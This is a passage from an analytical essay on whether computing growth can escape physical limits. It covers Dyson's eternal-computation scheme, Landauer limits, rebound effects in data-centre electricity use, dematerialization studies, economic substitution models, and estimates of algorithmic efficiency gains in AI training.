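Any α between these values works. With α = ¾, for example, total thought grows as t^(1/4), very slowly but without limit, while total energy approaches a fixed amount.

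But a very cold creature would have trouble getting rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks for a while, then sleeps for longer and longer periods while the heat radiates away.

Memory is another problem. A fixed number of atoms can store only a fixed number of digital bits, so a computer with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, even if its operations use no energy, as in a perfect reversible computer that runs for ever. *Scientific Eschatology* describes Dyson's solution, an analogue memory that uses the angles between a finite number of objects such as stars. Such a memory can keep growing if the universe expands without limit.

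Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which undermines the scheme. In an accelerating universe, by Krauss and Starkman's calculation, the temperature cannot fall below 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Erasing a bit therefore always takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite store of energy can erase only a finite number of bits.

Krauss and Starkman had already restated and attacked the scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* reports their conclusion that the steady slowing Dyson needs seems physically impossible. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* adds that their doubts extend to a universe whose expansion slows down. For instance, the alarm clock that wakes the sleeper each time must keep working for longer and longer on less and less energy.

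The objection from cosmic acceleration holds only if the acceleration lasts forever. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 gave hints that dark energy, which causes the acceleration, may be weakening. If it faded entirely, the minimum temperature would disappear and Dyson's arithmetic would work again. His scheme is the only one considered here that would satisfy the strong form of the independence claim, by getting unlimited computation from limited resources. But its computation would keep getting slower forever, which is the opposite of accelerating returns.

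### Are the limits too distant to matter?

Many people who expect explosive growth accept these limits but consider them irrelevant. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agrees that the laws of physics will probably prevent infinite growth in a finite time, but argues that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the planet into computronium would still change the world beyond recognition. In his account, inward growth, through better computers, stops at computronium, and outward growth, through more computers, stops when all the matter within reach has been used.

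This argument is convincing against the view that physics rules out a dramatic change. Even the nearest limit leaves silicon room to improve a few hundredfold, and the Landauer limit leaves room for about a millionfold improvement. But making the argument requires giving up the strong form of the claim that information processing is independent of its substrate, and it relies on comparing the present with the farthest limits. Hutter adds that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before computronium. If reversible computing remains impractical, the relevant limit is 20 doublings away in efficiency, rather than 119 doublings away in speed.

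Exponential growth could use up even a very large margin for improvement within decades. If the world's computers draw 50 gigawatts, roughly what data centres used in 2024, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about 3.4 million times as much power. Improving efficiency to the Landauer limit, with 30 erasures per operation, would increase the possible computation by another factor of about a million. Together, these allow growth by a factor of nearly four trillion, or 42 doublings. That growth would take 84 years if computation doubled every two years, or 32 years at the recent growth rate of AI computing power, 2.5-fold a year.

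If returns accelerated, computation would reach its physical limits even sooner. On Solomonoff's schedule of ever shorter doublings, which Hutter also quotes, all 119 doublings to Lloyd's limit would happen within four years.

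## Does using less per operation reduce the total resources used?

How soon computing reaches its physical limits depends on how much energy and matter all computers use together. Efficiency alone does not determine that total, because it also depends on how many operations people want:

total energy = number of operations × energy per operation

Total resource use falls only if efficiency grows faster than the number of operations. If operations per joule rise by 40% in a year and the number of operations rises by 30%, energy use falls by 7%. If the number of operations rises by 60% instead, energy use grows by 14%, even though each operation uses less energy.

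### Jevons and the rebound effect

According to an MIT article, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased England's coal consumption. His book *The Coal Question* gives the example of Scottish ironmakers, who between 1830 and 1863 cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, yet increased their total coal use tenfold. They must have been making over thirty times as much iron.

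Rebound is economists' term for the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Suppose a new chip halves the energy per operation. If people respond by running 50% more operations, energy use falls by a quarter instead of a half, so rebound has cancelled half of the saving. If they run twice as many operations as before, it has cancelled all of the saving. If they run three times as many, energy use rises by 50%, which economists call backfire.

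The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of an operation is proportional to the energy it needs, e, then

number of operations ∝ e^(−ε)

total energy ∝ e × e^(−ε) = e^(1 − ε)

| Elasticity ε | Operations after e halves | Total energy after e halves |
|---|---|---|
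| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | Rises by 41% |

In computing, though, electricity is only a small part of the price. Five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, so halving the chip's energy use would cut the total cost by less than 5%. A saving that small is unlikely to make buyers double the amount of computing they buy. For small improvements, a gain in energy efficiency alone would cause backfire only if ε were above 11. When computing's electricity use rises, it is therefore mostly because computers in general have become cheaper and more capable, and efficient chips are only part of the cause.

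### Eight years of nearly flat electricity use

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud services and AI, provide the best case for decoupling, in which output grows while resource use stays flat or falls. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimates their electricity use, and *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), written by a co-author, lists the main results.

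| World's data centres | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26-fold |
| Internet traffic | 11-fold |
| Compute instances | 6.5-fold |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Electricity use | 6% more, from 194 to 205 TWh |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one server can do the work of several. Energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, which is good evidence for the efficiency claim over that period, though an instance is not a fixed number of operations.

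But the amount of computing grew 6.5-fold while efficiency improved only about 6.2-fold, so electricity use still rose by 6%.

Some of the gains could happen only once. The energy used by computing equipment rose 41%, from 92 TWh in 2010 to 130 TWh in 2018, according to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. Total use stayed nearly flat because cooling and other overheads fell from 102 TWh to 75 TWh. Eliminating these overheads completely would have saved only another 75 TWh. Most of the work also moved out of small, inefficient server rooms. These held 79% of compute instances in 2010, but by 2018 cloud data centres held 89%, leaving few to move.

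Masanet and colleagues judged that the remaining savings could offset one more doubling of demand if governments and companies kept working on efficiency. They did not claim that electricity use would stay flat indefinitely.

### What AI did to the total

Electricity use then began to climb. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the roughly 415 TWh in 2024, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. They used 155 TWh that year, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), by Hannah Ritchie. These figures imply that use by all other data centres grew by only about 6%.

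Other estimates differ considerably. The consultancy Gartner (2026) gives 447 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, a rise of 26%. Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. Ritchie also cites an S&P Global series that gives 788 TWh for 2025, a higher figure partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, warn that many recent assessments of AI lack rigour and that all its effects are deeply uncertain. But all three series show strong growth.

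Total electricity use rose while efficiency was improving faster than ever. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year because of better software and chips. If people had kept asking for the same tasks, a 50% rise in electricity would have powered 15 times as many of them. Instead, many people moved on to harder tasks. Ritchie reports Google's estimate that a typical text question to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, and the IEA's estimate that a request that makes an AI agent reason through many steps uses about 50 watt-hours, or about 200 times as much.

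This differs from the rebound Jevons described because a fall in price is not the only cause. Ironmakers used cheaper heat to make more of the same iron, whereas AI companies use cheaper operations to offer new services. Ostrovsky (2026) makes a similar point for Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, arguing that the extra energy used by larger models outweighs the savings from efficiency, and that these models' greater abilities attract more customers.

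Much of the growth in computing comes from using more power, and this is clearest in the largest machines. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The speed of these top-ranked systems, in 16-bit floating-point operations per second, grew 2.5-fold a year, and the power they needed grew 2.0-fold a year.

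Dividing the overall growth rate by the growth rate of power gives 1.25-fold a year for efficiency, but Pilz and colleagues measured efficiency directly and found 1.34-fold. Rounding explains most of the difference, because the 13-month doubling time they give for power works out to 1.9-fold a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 is about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency therefore accounted for about a third of the growth and extra power for the other two thirds.

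In March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Growth has not slowed since. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had been doubling every 10 months since mid-2024, or growing 2.3-fold a year.

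### When would data centres need all the electricity?

The world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, so data centres used 1.5% of it. At 17% growth a year, their use doubles every 4.4 years. The time until they would need everything now generated is

ln(31,800 / 485) / ln(1.17) = 26.6 years

This would happen in about 2052. The table shows how little the date changes when supply grows as well.

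| Growth in data-centre use | World electricity supply | First year in which data centres would need all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 17% a year | Fixed at the 2025 level | 2052 |
| 17% a year | Twice the 2025 level | 2057 |
| 17% a year | Growing by 3% a year | 2058 |
| 17% a year | 100 times the 2025 level | 2081 |
| 26% a year, from Gartner's 447 TWh | Fixed at the 2025 level | 2044 |

The table shows only that there is a ceiling and that exponential growth reaches it within decades. Its dates are not forecasts, because homes and factories would be bidding against data centres for electricity long before 2052, and the price would rise. The IEA's projection for 2030 already assumes slower growth, of about 14% a year.

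A single machine would reach the limit even sooner. If the leading AI supercomputer needed 9 gigawatts in mid-2030 and its power demand kept doubling every year, by early 2039 it would need all the electricity the world now generates. Growth in the largest machines' power demand must therefore slow soon, whatever happens to efficiency.

Reaching the ceiling on power would slow the growth of computing but not stop it. If power grows by 17% a year and efficiency by 40%, computation grows by 64%. Once power stops growing, computation can still grow by 40% a year until efficiency approaches its limit. For silicon, that may be less than two decades away, so computing could well reach both limits within a few years of each other.

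### How much matter does a chip need?

Smart lists matter as one of the four resources that computing saves. A finished chip contains very little matter, but making one takes far more. In "The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip" (2002), Eric Williams, Robert Ayres and Miriam Heller estimated that producing and using a two-gram, 32-megabyte memory chip took 1,600 grams of fossil fuel and 72 grams of chemicals, together over 800 times the chip's weight. The factory also used 32 kilograms of water and 700 grams of gases, mostly nitrogen.

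Their explanation is that a chip is extremely pure and orderly, and purity takes energy. Turning quartz into silicon wafers used 160 times as much energy as making ordinary silicon. So the purity and order that let a chip do so much with so little matter also take a lot of matter and energy to produce. But a memory chip now holds around a hundred times as much data as the one they studied. Unless the inputs per chip have risen by as much, the matter needed to store each bit has fallen, as the efficiency claim predicts.

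The finished hardware also contains much more than silicon. In 2025, Sophia Falk and colleagues chemically analysed an Nvidia A100, an AI processor from 2020, and its board. They found 32 elements, and most of the mass was copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel. A complete server rack, which is about the size of a large refrigerator, can weigh more than a pickup truck, according to the IEA.

Smart is right that such machines are becoming denser. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. But companies are also installing more of them. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading supercomputers grew by 60% a year, about as fast as the speed of each chip.

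Suppliers have had trouble keeping up with demand. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast, stacked memory in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Data centres wait years for grid connections, and some developers have turned to their own gas turbines. These are scarce too, since orders rose by 70% in 2025. A site that relies on them also needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because turbines sometimes fail or need repair.

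These shortages are weak evidence against the strong form of the independence claim, because the world is not running out of silicon or gas turbines, and high prices give firms a reason to build more factories. But while the shortages last, they affect rebound. Gartner says that power now limits AI capacity. A company with a fixed 100-megawatt connection and more customers than it can serve will use all 100 megawatts, so more efficient chips give it more computation but save no electricity.

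### Fifty-seven technologies and no falling total

Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, asked whether technical progress ever reduces the total amount of material that people use. They assumed that the material needed for a given function falls at the same rate, k, at which the technology improves. Demand pushes the other way, so total use falls only if

population growth − k + ε(k + growth in income per person) < 0

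For simplicity, they assumed that demand responds equally strongly to lower prices and higher incomes, so one ε covers both. With population growing by 1% a year, income per person by 3% and ε at 0.5, k has to exceed 5% a year for total resource use to fall. If ε is 1 or more, no rate of improvement is fast enough, because every gain in efficiency raises demand by at least as much.

They applied the test to 57 technologies with known trends in price and production: 40 chemicals and other materials, 13 energy technologies, and four kinds of hardware. Total material use did not fall for any of them. For memory chips, which improved by 44% a year on a logarithmic scale, they estimated ε at 1.28.

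The result is less certain for computing than it sounds. Magee and Devezas inferred the amount of material per function from falling prices rather than measuring it, and prices can fall for other reasons, such as higher factory output. For transistors and hard disks, production grew exactly as fast as prices fell, so the two effects cancelled. Both technologies fail the test only because the formula adds 2% for population growth. Production figures normally cover the whole market, so they probably already include population growth, and the formula seems to count it twice. Without the extra 2%, the calculation shows constant material use for both technologies.

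Their figures for silicon itself are more informative. The number of transistors sold per year rose about a billionfold between 1968 and 2005, while the world's use of silicon has grown by 345% since 1970, more slowly than the economy. Much of that growth came from outside electronics, and solar panels now use more silicon than chips do. The very large gain in efficiency still did not reduce total silicon use.

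Magee and Devezas also found that the use of six out of 69 materials declined between 1960 and 2010. Governments had restricted four of them (asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium) because they are toxic. Other materials had probably replaced the remaining two, tellurium and wool, and the use of synthetic fibres grew by more than the use of wool fell. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?* objects that tonnes are a poor measure of environmental harm, because production methods differ so much between materials. Tonnes are an equally poor measure of scarcity, because a tonne of sand is far easier to find than a tonne of tellurium.

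The formula leaves out the replacement of one technology by another, the process Kurzweil and Smart rely on. Magee and Devezas acknowledge this omission and consider replacement the most hopeful possibility. If video calls replaced most long-distance travel, for instance, total material use might fall. Their study shows that greater efficiency within a technology has not reduced total use, but it does not test whether replacing one technology with another can.

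### An Internet that runs out of electricity

The biomathematician Rafael Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argues against Kurzweil in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* that the law of accelerating returns assumes unlimited energy. "Noosphere" is an old word for the sphere of human thought, which he identifies with the Internet. He starts in 2013 with 1,000 exabytes of stored data and an Internet that uses 2% of the world's electricity, the output of 30 nuclear power plants. He concludes that by about 2062 the Internet would need 1,500 plants, or all the electricity the world produces.

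The simulation does not support this date. He says that the data double every two years, but his program uses the equation dy/dt = 2y, with time in years, which doubles the data every (ln 2)/2 years, or about four months. By 2030 the program has over a trillion times as much data as doubling every two years would give.

Lahoz-Beltra's date for electricity comes from linear growth, not exponential growth. In his model, the Internet needs 990 plants in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062, an increase of 30 a year. If he had let electricity use double every two years along with the data, the Internet would have needed the whole supply by about 2024. This did not happen because energy per byte fell, and his model leaves such gains out. The model also keeps the electricity supply fixed. His date is only ten years from the 2052 calculated above, but this is a coincidence.

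He then proposes a different model, in which the Internet is a predator and electricity its prey:

dE/dt = E(a − cN)

dN/dt = N(−b + cE)

E is the supply of electricity, N is the size of the Internet, and a, b and c are constants. In this model, which Lahoz-Beltra himself calls a metaphor, the Internet is the predator and electricity is the prey, and they rise and fall in cycles as they would in nature. A larger Internet uses up electricity, shrinks for lack of it and lets the supply recover. But power stations do not reproduce, and using their output does not destroy them. Demand from data centres leads companies to build more power stations, so the model gets the effect of demand on supply backwards.

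His general objection is still correct, since no exponential can continue on a fixed supply of energy. But his position is closer to Kurzweil's than he may have intended. He thinks a singularity remains possible if a new kind of computer comes first, and he suggests one that uses DNA for memory. This repeats the succession claim and needs the same evidence as Kurzweil's version.

### Does growing use show a limit or value?

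Defenders of accelerating returns can reply that growing resource use is a sign of success, because people buy more computing when it is worth more to them than the electricity and metal it takes. The IEA reports that major AI providers' revenue rose fivefold over the past year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If these figures are comparable, revenue per kilowatt-hour more than tripled.

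They can add that the supply of energy will grow too. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for AI chips will probably be able to pay for power, since it costs far less than the chips. He points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. He thinks US power generation has stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that it will probably grow enough to meet the new demand. AI's energy use also has plenty of room to grow for now, since Ritchie estimates that it is only 0.1 to 0.2% of the world's primary energy use.

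This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rising electricity use has already brought computing to its limit. It is also compatible with STEM compression, which concerns resources per computation, not the total. But it does not support the strong form of the independence claim, because growth that continues by building more power stations still depends on power stations. If the power that data centres draw grew by 17% a year from its 2024 level, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 3.4 million times that level, in about 96 years.

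A better reply is that computers save resources elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use, if firms overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, over seven times what data centres used in 2025. *Rebound effects of progress in information technology* (2006) accepts that computers have enormous potential to make society more sustainable, but calls their practical use "a field of systematically wasted opportunities". AI could also offset some of the saving by speeding up economic growth, which the IEA estimates could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035.

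Even if firms achieved the whole saving and data centres could use all of it as electricity, it would cover only about 14 years of growth at 17% a year.

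## Can better ideas and software sustain growth on fixed matter and energy?

If computers' power use and the number of operations per joule both stop rising, the number of operations per second stops rising too. People could still get more out of each operation, because a better program finds the same answer in fewer steps and a better idea makes the answer worth more. Defenders of the independence claim can therefore appeal to knowledge instead, which seems to need little matter or energy. Their argument is then about results or value, whereas the efficiency claim is about resources per operation.

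### Overshoot and substitution

Economists argued about this question long before Kurzweil. In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Tom Murphy reports that most runs of the model ended in collapse before 2100. Even with doubled resources, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls, the model produced a decline unless industrial output and births were explicitly limited from 1975 onwards.

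Collapse is different from levelling off. On a logistic curve, growth slows as soon as x gets near its ceiling K, so x never passes it. In the 1972 model the brake works late, because pollution and depletion take decades to restrain consumption. A simple equation shows what a delay of τ years does:

dx/dt = r·x(t)·[1 − x(t − τ)/K]

Growth now depends on how close x was to the ceiling K τ years ago. If rτ is more than about 0.37, x overshoots K and falls back. At 3% growth a year, a delay of a little over 12 years is enough to cause an overshoot. If the overshoot also damages the resource, K falls and so does x. Faster growth leaves less time to react. AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, which makes r about 0.92, so in this equation a delay of five months would cause an overshoot, and power stations take years to build.

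Murphy adds that history has not yet differed significantly from the model runs that end in collapse. This only weakly supports the model, because many of those runs show growth until the middle of this century.

Economists objected to the model itself. According to Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, William Nordhaus and others complained that it made too little allowance for technical progress and for replacing scarce resources with other things. In 1974 Solow and Stiglitz each worked out how far this could go, using a standard formula for output:

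Y = A·M^α·R^β·L^(1 − α − β)

Here A is technology, M is machines and buildings, R is the resource used each year and L is labour. Stiglitz showed that consumption per person can stay constant forever on a finite stock of the resource if technology improves at a rate of at least β times the rate of population growth. If β is 0.05 and population grows by 1% a year, technology needs to improve by at least 0.05% a year.

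The condition is easy to meet because the formula lets other inputs replace almost all of the resource. If R fell to a trillionth of its initial level, output would still be a quarter of what it was, since (10⁻¹²)^0.05 is 0.25. The world extracts roughly 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, and a trillionth of that is 100 kilograms, which could not sustain a quarter of the world economy.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above has a σ of 1. A more general version, with energy E and all other inputs N, is

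Y = [0.1·E^ρ + 0.9·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At the start, E, N and Y are all 1, and a tenth of all spending goes to energy. The table shows what happens if energy stays fixed while everything else, including knowledge, grows a thousandfold.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Energy's share of spending | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 times | 99% | 10 times |
| 1 | 501 times | 10% | None |
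| 2 | 816 times | 0.4% | None |

If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however much people learn. The economists and their critics therefore disagree largely about whether σ stays at one or above when energy becomes very scarce compared with everything else.

### Ideas that many people can use at once

Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth gives a reason to expect knowledge to keep accumulating. Any number of bakers can use the same recipe at once, while a bag of flour makes only one batch of bread. Doubling a country's bakers, ovens and flour doubles its bread output with the old recipe and more than doubles it with a better one. Algorithms are an even clearer case, since copying one to every computer in the world costs almost nothing.

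In Romer's argument, people can share an idea at no cost, but using it still takes physical resources. Every copy of the algorithm has to run on a computer, and every baker needs flour.

Ayres, who also co-wrote the study of the 1.7-kilogram microchip, argued against *The Limits to Growth* in a formal debate in 1973 and had defended envelope curves in forecasting. By 2006 he doubted that exponential growth would last. In his view, the economy grew largely because engineers kept getting more useful work, such as motion and heat, out of each unit of fuel. Cheaper work raised demand, and larger-scale production lowered costs further. But the largest gains in US conversion efficiency came before 1970. He also complained that Romer and Kurzweil concentrated on information technology, health and basic science and overlooked food, clothing, housing and transport.

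The US economy was about 40% larger in 2024 than in 2006, although Ayres thought its growth could soon stop altogether. Growth averaged about 2% a year, down from over 3% in the second half of the twentieth century, so he was right that it would slow, whether or not energy conversion was the reason.

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil reaches a similar view in *Growth* (2019). *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), a review of the book, describes how Smil finds S-curves in everything from sunflowers to mobile phone adoption and argues that the planet's resources limit human activity as light limits a sunflower. He does not think the curves show where the limit is. Earlier writers had fitted an S-curve to Mozart's output and concluded that he had used up 91% of his creativity by the time he died at 35. Smil found four other curves that also fit well, but their estimates of how many works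 Mozart would have written by age 50 ranged from under 800 to over 1,300. A record of past ideas is evidently a poor guide to how many are left, so Smil bases his case on soil, water and other physical resources.

### Growth on a fixed supply of energy

Murphy tries to show that physics limits the economy as well as energy use. He begins with energy use, which grows tenfold every century at 2.3% a year, roughly the historical rate. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts. After about 400 years of such growth, it would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and after 1,300 years, as much as the Sun's whole output.

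Waste heat would cause trouble on Earth at about the same time, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy's estimate of the surface temperature in kelvin is

T = [(961 + p) / (4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^(1/4) + 33

The 961 is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre of its cross-section, p is the waste heat on the same basis, and 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. In 2000, p was about 0.11. For the temperature to reach 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, p would have to be about 2,070, or 19,000 times as much. At tenfold growth per century, p would reach that level in 427 years. Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this heating, because they use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but then the supply of sunlight is the limit.

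This part of the argument is very strong. It applies to any energy source on Earth, and moving into space only delays the end of growth.

Murphy then asks whether the economy could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy. Greater efficiency would help for a while, but his blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) estimates that society as a whole could become only about twice as efficient, because engines and power stations that run on heat use two thirds of US energy and cannot improve much further. Computing has far more room to improve, since a leading chip still uses about a million times the Landauer limit. Once efficiency gains run out, growth would have to come from activities that need hardly any energy. If half of the economy depends on physical resources and stays the same size while the whole economy grows tenfold per century, its share falls to 5% after one century and 0.5%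 after two.

In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, his reconstruction of a dinner conversation with an economist, Murphy calls it absurd that energy's share of the economy could keep shrinking toward zero. If energy cost next to nothing, one person could buy all of it and bring everything else to a halt. People would then pay more for it, so its share must have a floor, perhaps 1%. Once energy reaches that floor, he argues, any further growth is only inflation.

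The last step is a mistake, because people can really become richer while energy becomes more expensive. In the middle row of the table above, energy keeps a 10% share of spending. Its price rises as people can afford more of everything else, and output still grows 501-fold. It would also be hard for anyone to buy up all the energy, since the price would soar long before they had finished.

A σ below one would stop growth, as in the top row, where energy takes almost all spending. Murphy is right that some needs work like this. Heating a litre of water by one degree always takes 4,184 joules, and people have to eat. But a fixed need for food does not limit the value of music or medicine, so he would have to show that everything people value has such a minimum.

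In the dialogue, the economist imagines chefs who make ever better desserts from the same ingredients. Murphy was not impressed at the time, but in an epilogue he concedes that a rising quality of life on fixed energy is a form of economic growth. He thinks this growth might continue for thousands of years but doubts it could do so at 2% a year, so his remaining disagreement with the economist is mainly about the rate.

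### Value per atom

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the world economy could not keep doubling every 15 years. *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) quotes his calculation that 10,000 years at that rate would bring 667 doublings and multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the economy would already equal one such person per atom after 3,000 years.

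Hanson was answering Bryan Caplan, another economist, who had objected to Hanson's earlier remark that the supply of atoms would limit growth. In a post on Econlib (2009), Caplan wrote that "economics is about value, not matter". He argued that once people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having whatever they want. In *Robin's Atoms*, he replied to Hanson's calculation by imagining a universe that contains one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god.

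Hanson argues in a blog post, also called *Limits To Growth*, that no virtual world could raise the living standard of a creature like us by a factor of 10¹⁴⁰. If a person's satisfaction is the square root of their standard of living, with subsistence counted as one, then today's average of about 20 times subsistence gives a satisfaction of 4.5, and 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence gives 10⁷⁰. Imagine that someone at subsistence can have either today's average for certain or a gamble that gives the higher standard only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. The chance of winning is 10⁻⁶⁹, so the gamble's expected satisfaction is about 10, and the person should take it. Hardly anyone would, so on these assumptions human lives cannot get that good.

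Holden Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, makes the same point without using dice. He supposes that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and then that every atom in the galaxy is a person whose every second is that good. Growth of 2% a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky asks why anyone should expect such growth when the present trend is a couple of centuries old, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

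Whether these arguments hold depends on what 2% growth measures. Statisticians usually compare each year's output with the previous year's, using prices from around that time, and multiply the yearly ratios together. Computing therefore counts only in proportion to what people spend on it. The cost of a computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, but nobody became trillions of times better off. Similarly, small yearly improvements could in principle add up to a factor of 10¹⁴⁰ in the official index, even if people didn't find life anywhere near that much better. Hanson and Karnofsky mean how much better life becomes, and Karnofsky says he assumes "really real growth". Their arguments are convincing for that measure but not for an index of output.

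More generally, value cannot grow without limit on fixed resources if it depends on what actually happens, although the limit could be extremely far away. A fixed amount of matter and energy can perform only so many operations in a year and store only so many bits. It can therefore produce only a finite number of different years, and one of these must be at least as good as all the others. Knowledge also has a maximum, because it has to be stored in something.

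### More capability from the same operations

Knowing a better algorithm can substitute for having faster hardware. A simple way to sort a million numbers is to take them one at a time and compare each with those already sorted until its place is found. This takes about 250 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 19 million, so switching to it is like using a computer about 13,000 times as fast.

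But merge sort also shows that such gains can end. A million numbers can be in so many different orders that any method based on comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort is within 3% of this minimum, so nearly the only way to speed it up is to use a faster computer.

Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to train an AI model. Developers have reduced the amount they use by choosing better data, by balancing the size of a model against the amount of data, and by building models that use only some of their parts for each word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a more efficient model as one that reaches the same performance with less computation, and says that efficiency has improved 2- to 6-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3-fold, a figure from 2024.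 At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier one with less training. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but the paper has few examples and calls the method "quite unreliable". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, has published an estimate of about 60-fold a year.

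The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading, because a later developer knows the result is possible and can train on the output of stronger models. An estimate based on how few resources others need to match an old result will therefore tend to be higher than one based on the methods used at the frontier. A model can also match another on a test without being as capable in general.

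*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency at fixed tasks from the ability to do harder ones. It assumes that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown about 6.9-fold a year since 2023. It attributes 46% of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) to algorithms and the rest to more computation. If the two causes act independently, task length would still grow about 2.4-fold a year with computation held constant, so software can provide rapid growth without more hardware for a time.

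### Do better algorithms need more hardware?

The effects of better algorithms and larger models may not be neatly separable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improvements which help equally at every scale account for only a small share of algorithmic gains, and that most of the rest depend on training larger models.

Suppose that an old method needs N² steps for a problem of size N and a new one needs N^1.5. The new method cuts the number of steps by a factor of √N, which is 10 for a problem of size 100 and 100 for a problem of size 10,000. As computers grow and people tackle larger problems, the measured gain rises from 10 to 100 without any further invention. If hardware stops growing, this increase stops too. The measured rate of improvement also depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison, which is another reason the estimates disagree.

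Researchers also need hardware to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas by training AI models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In the main one, thinking and computation replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they barely substitute for each other, so more thinking gives almost no extra progress without more computers. The paper's data are limited, and it leaves open which model is right.

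*Efficiency vs Capability* uses a middle value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between computation and thinking. If the two count equally at the start, fixed computation limits research to about three times its present speed, even with unlimited thinking. The limit would be higher if better algorithms also reduced the computation each experiment needs, since the same computers could then run more experiments.

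### More research for each gain

New ideas also take more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth with the number of researchers. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making growth any faster.

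They describe this with the equation

growth rate of A = c·S·A^(−θ)

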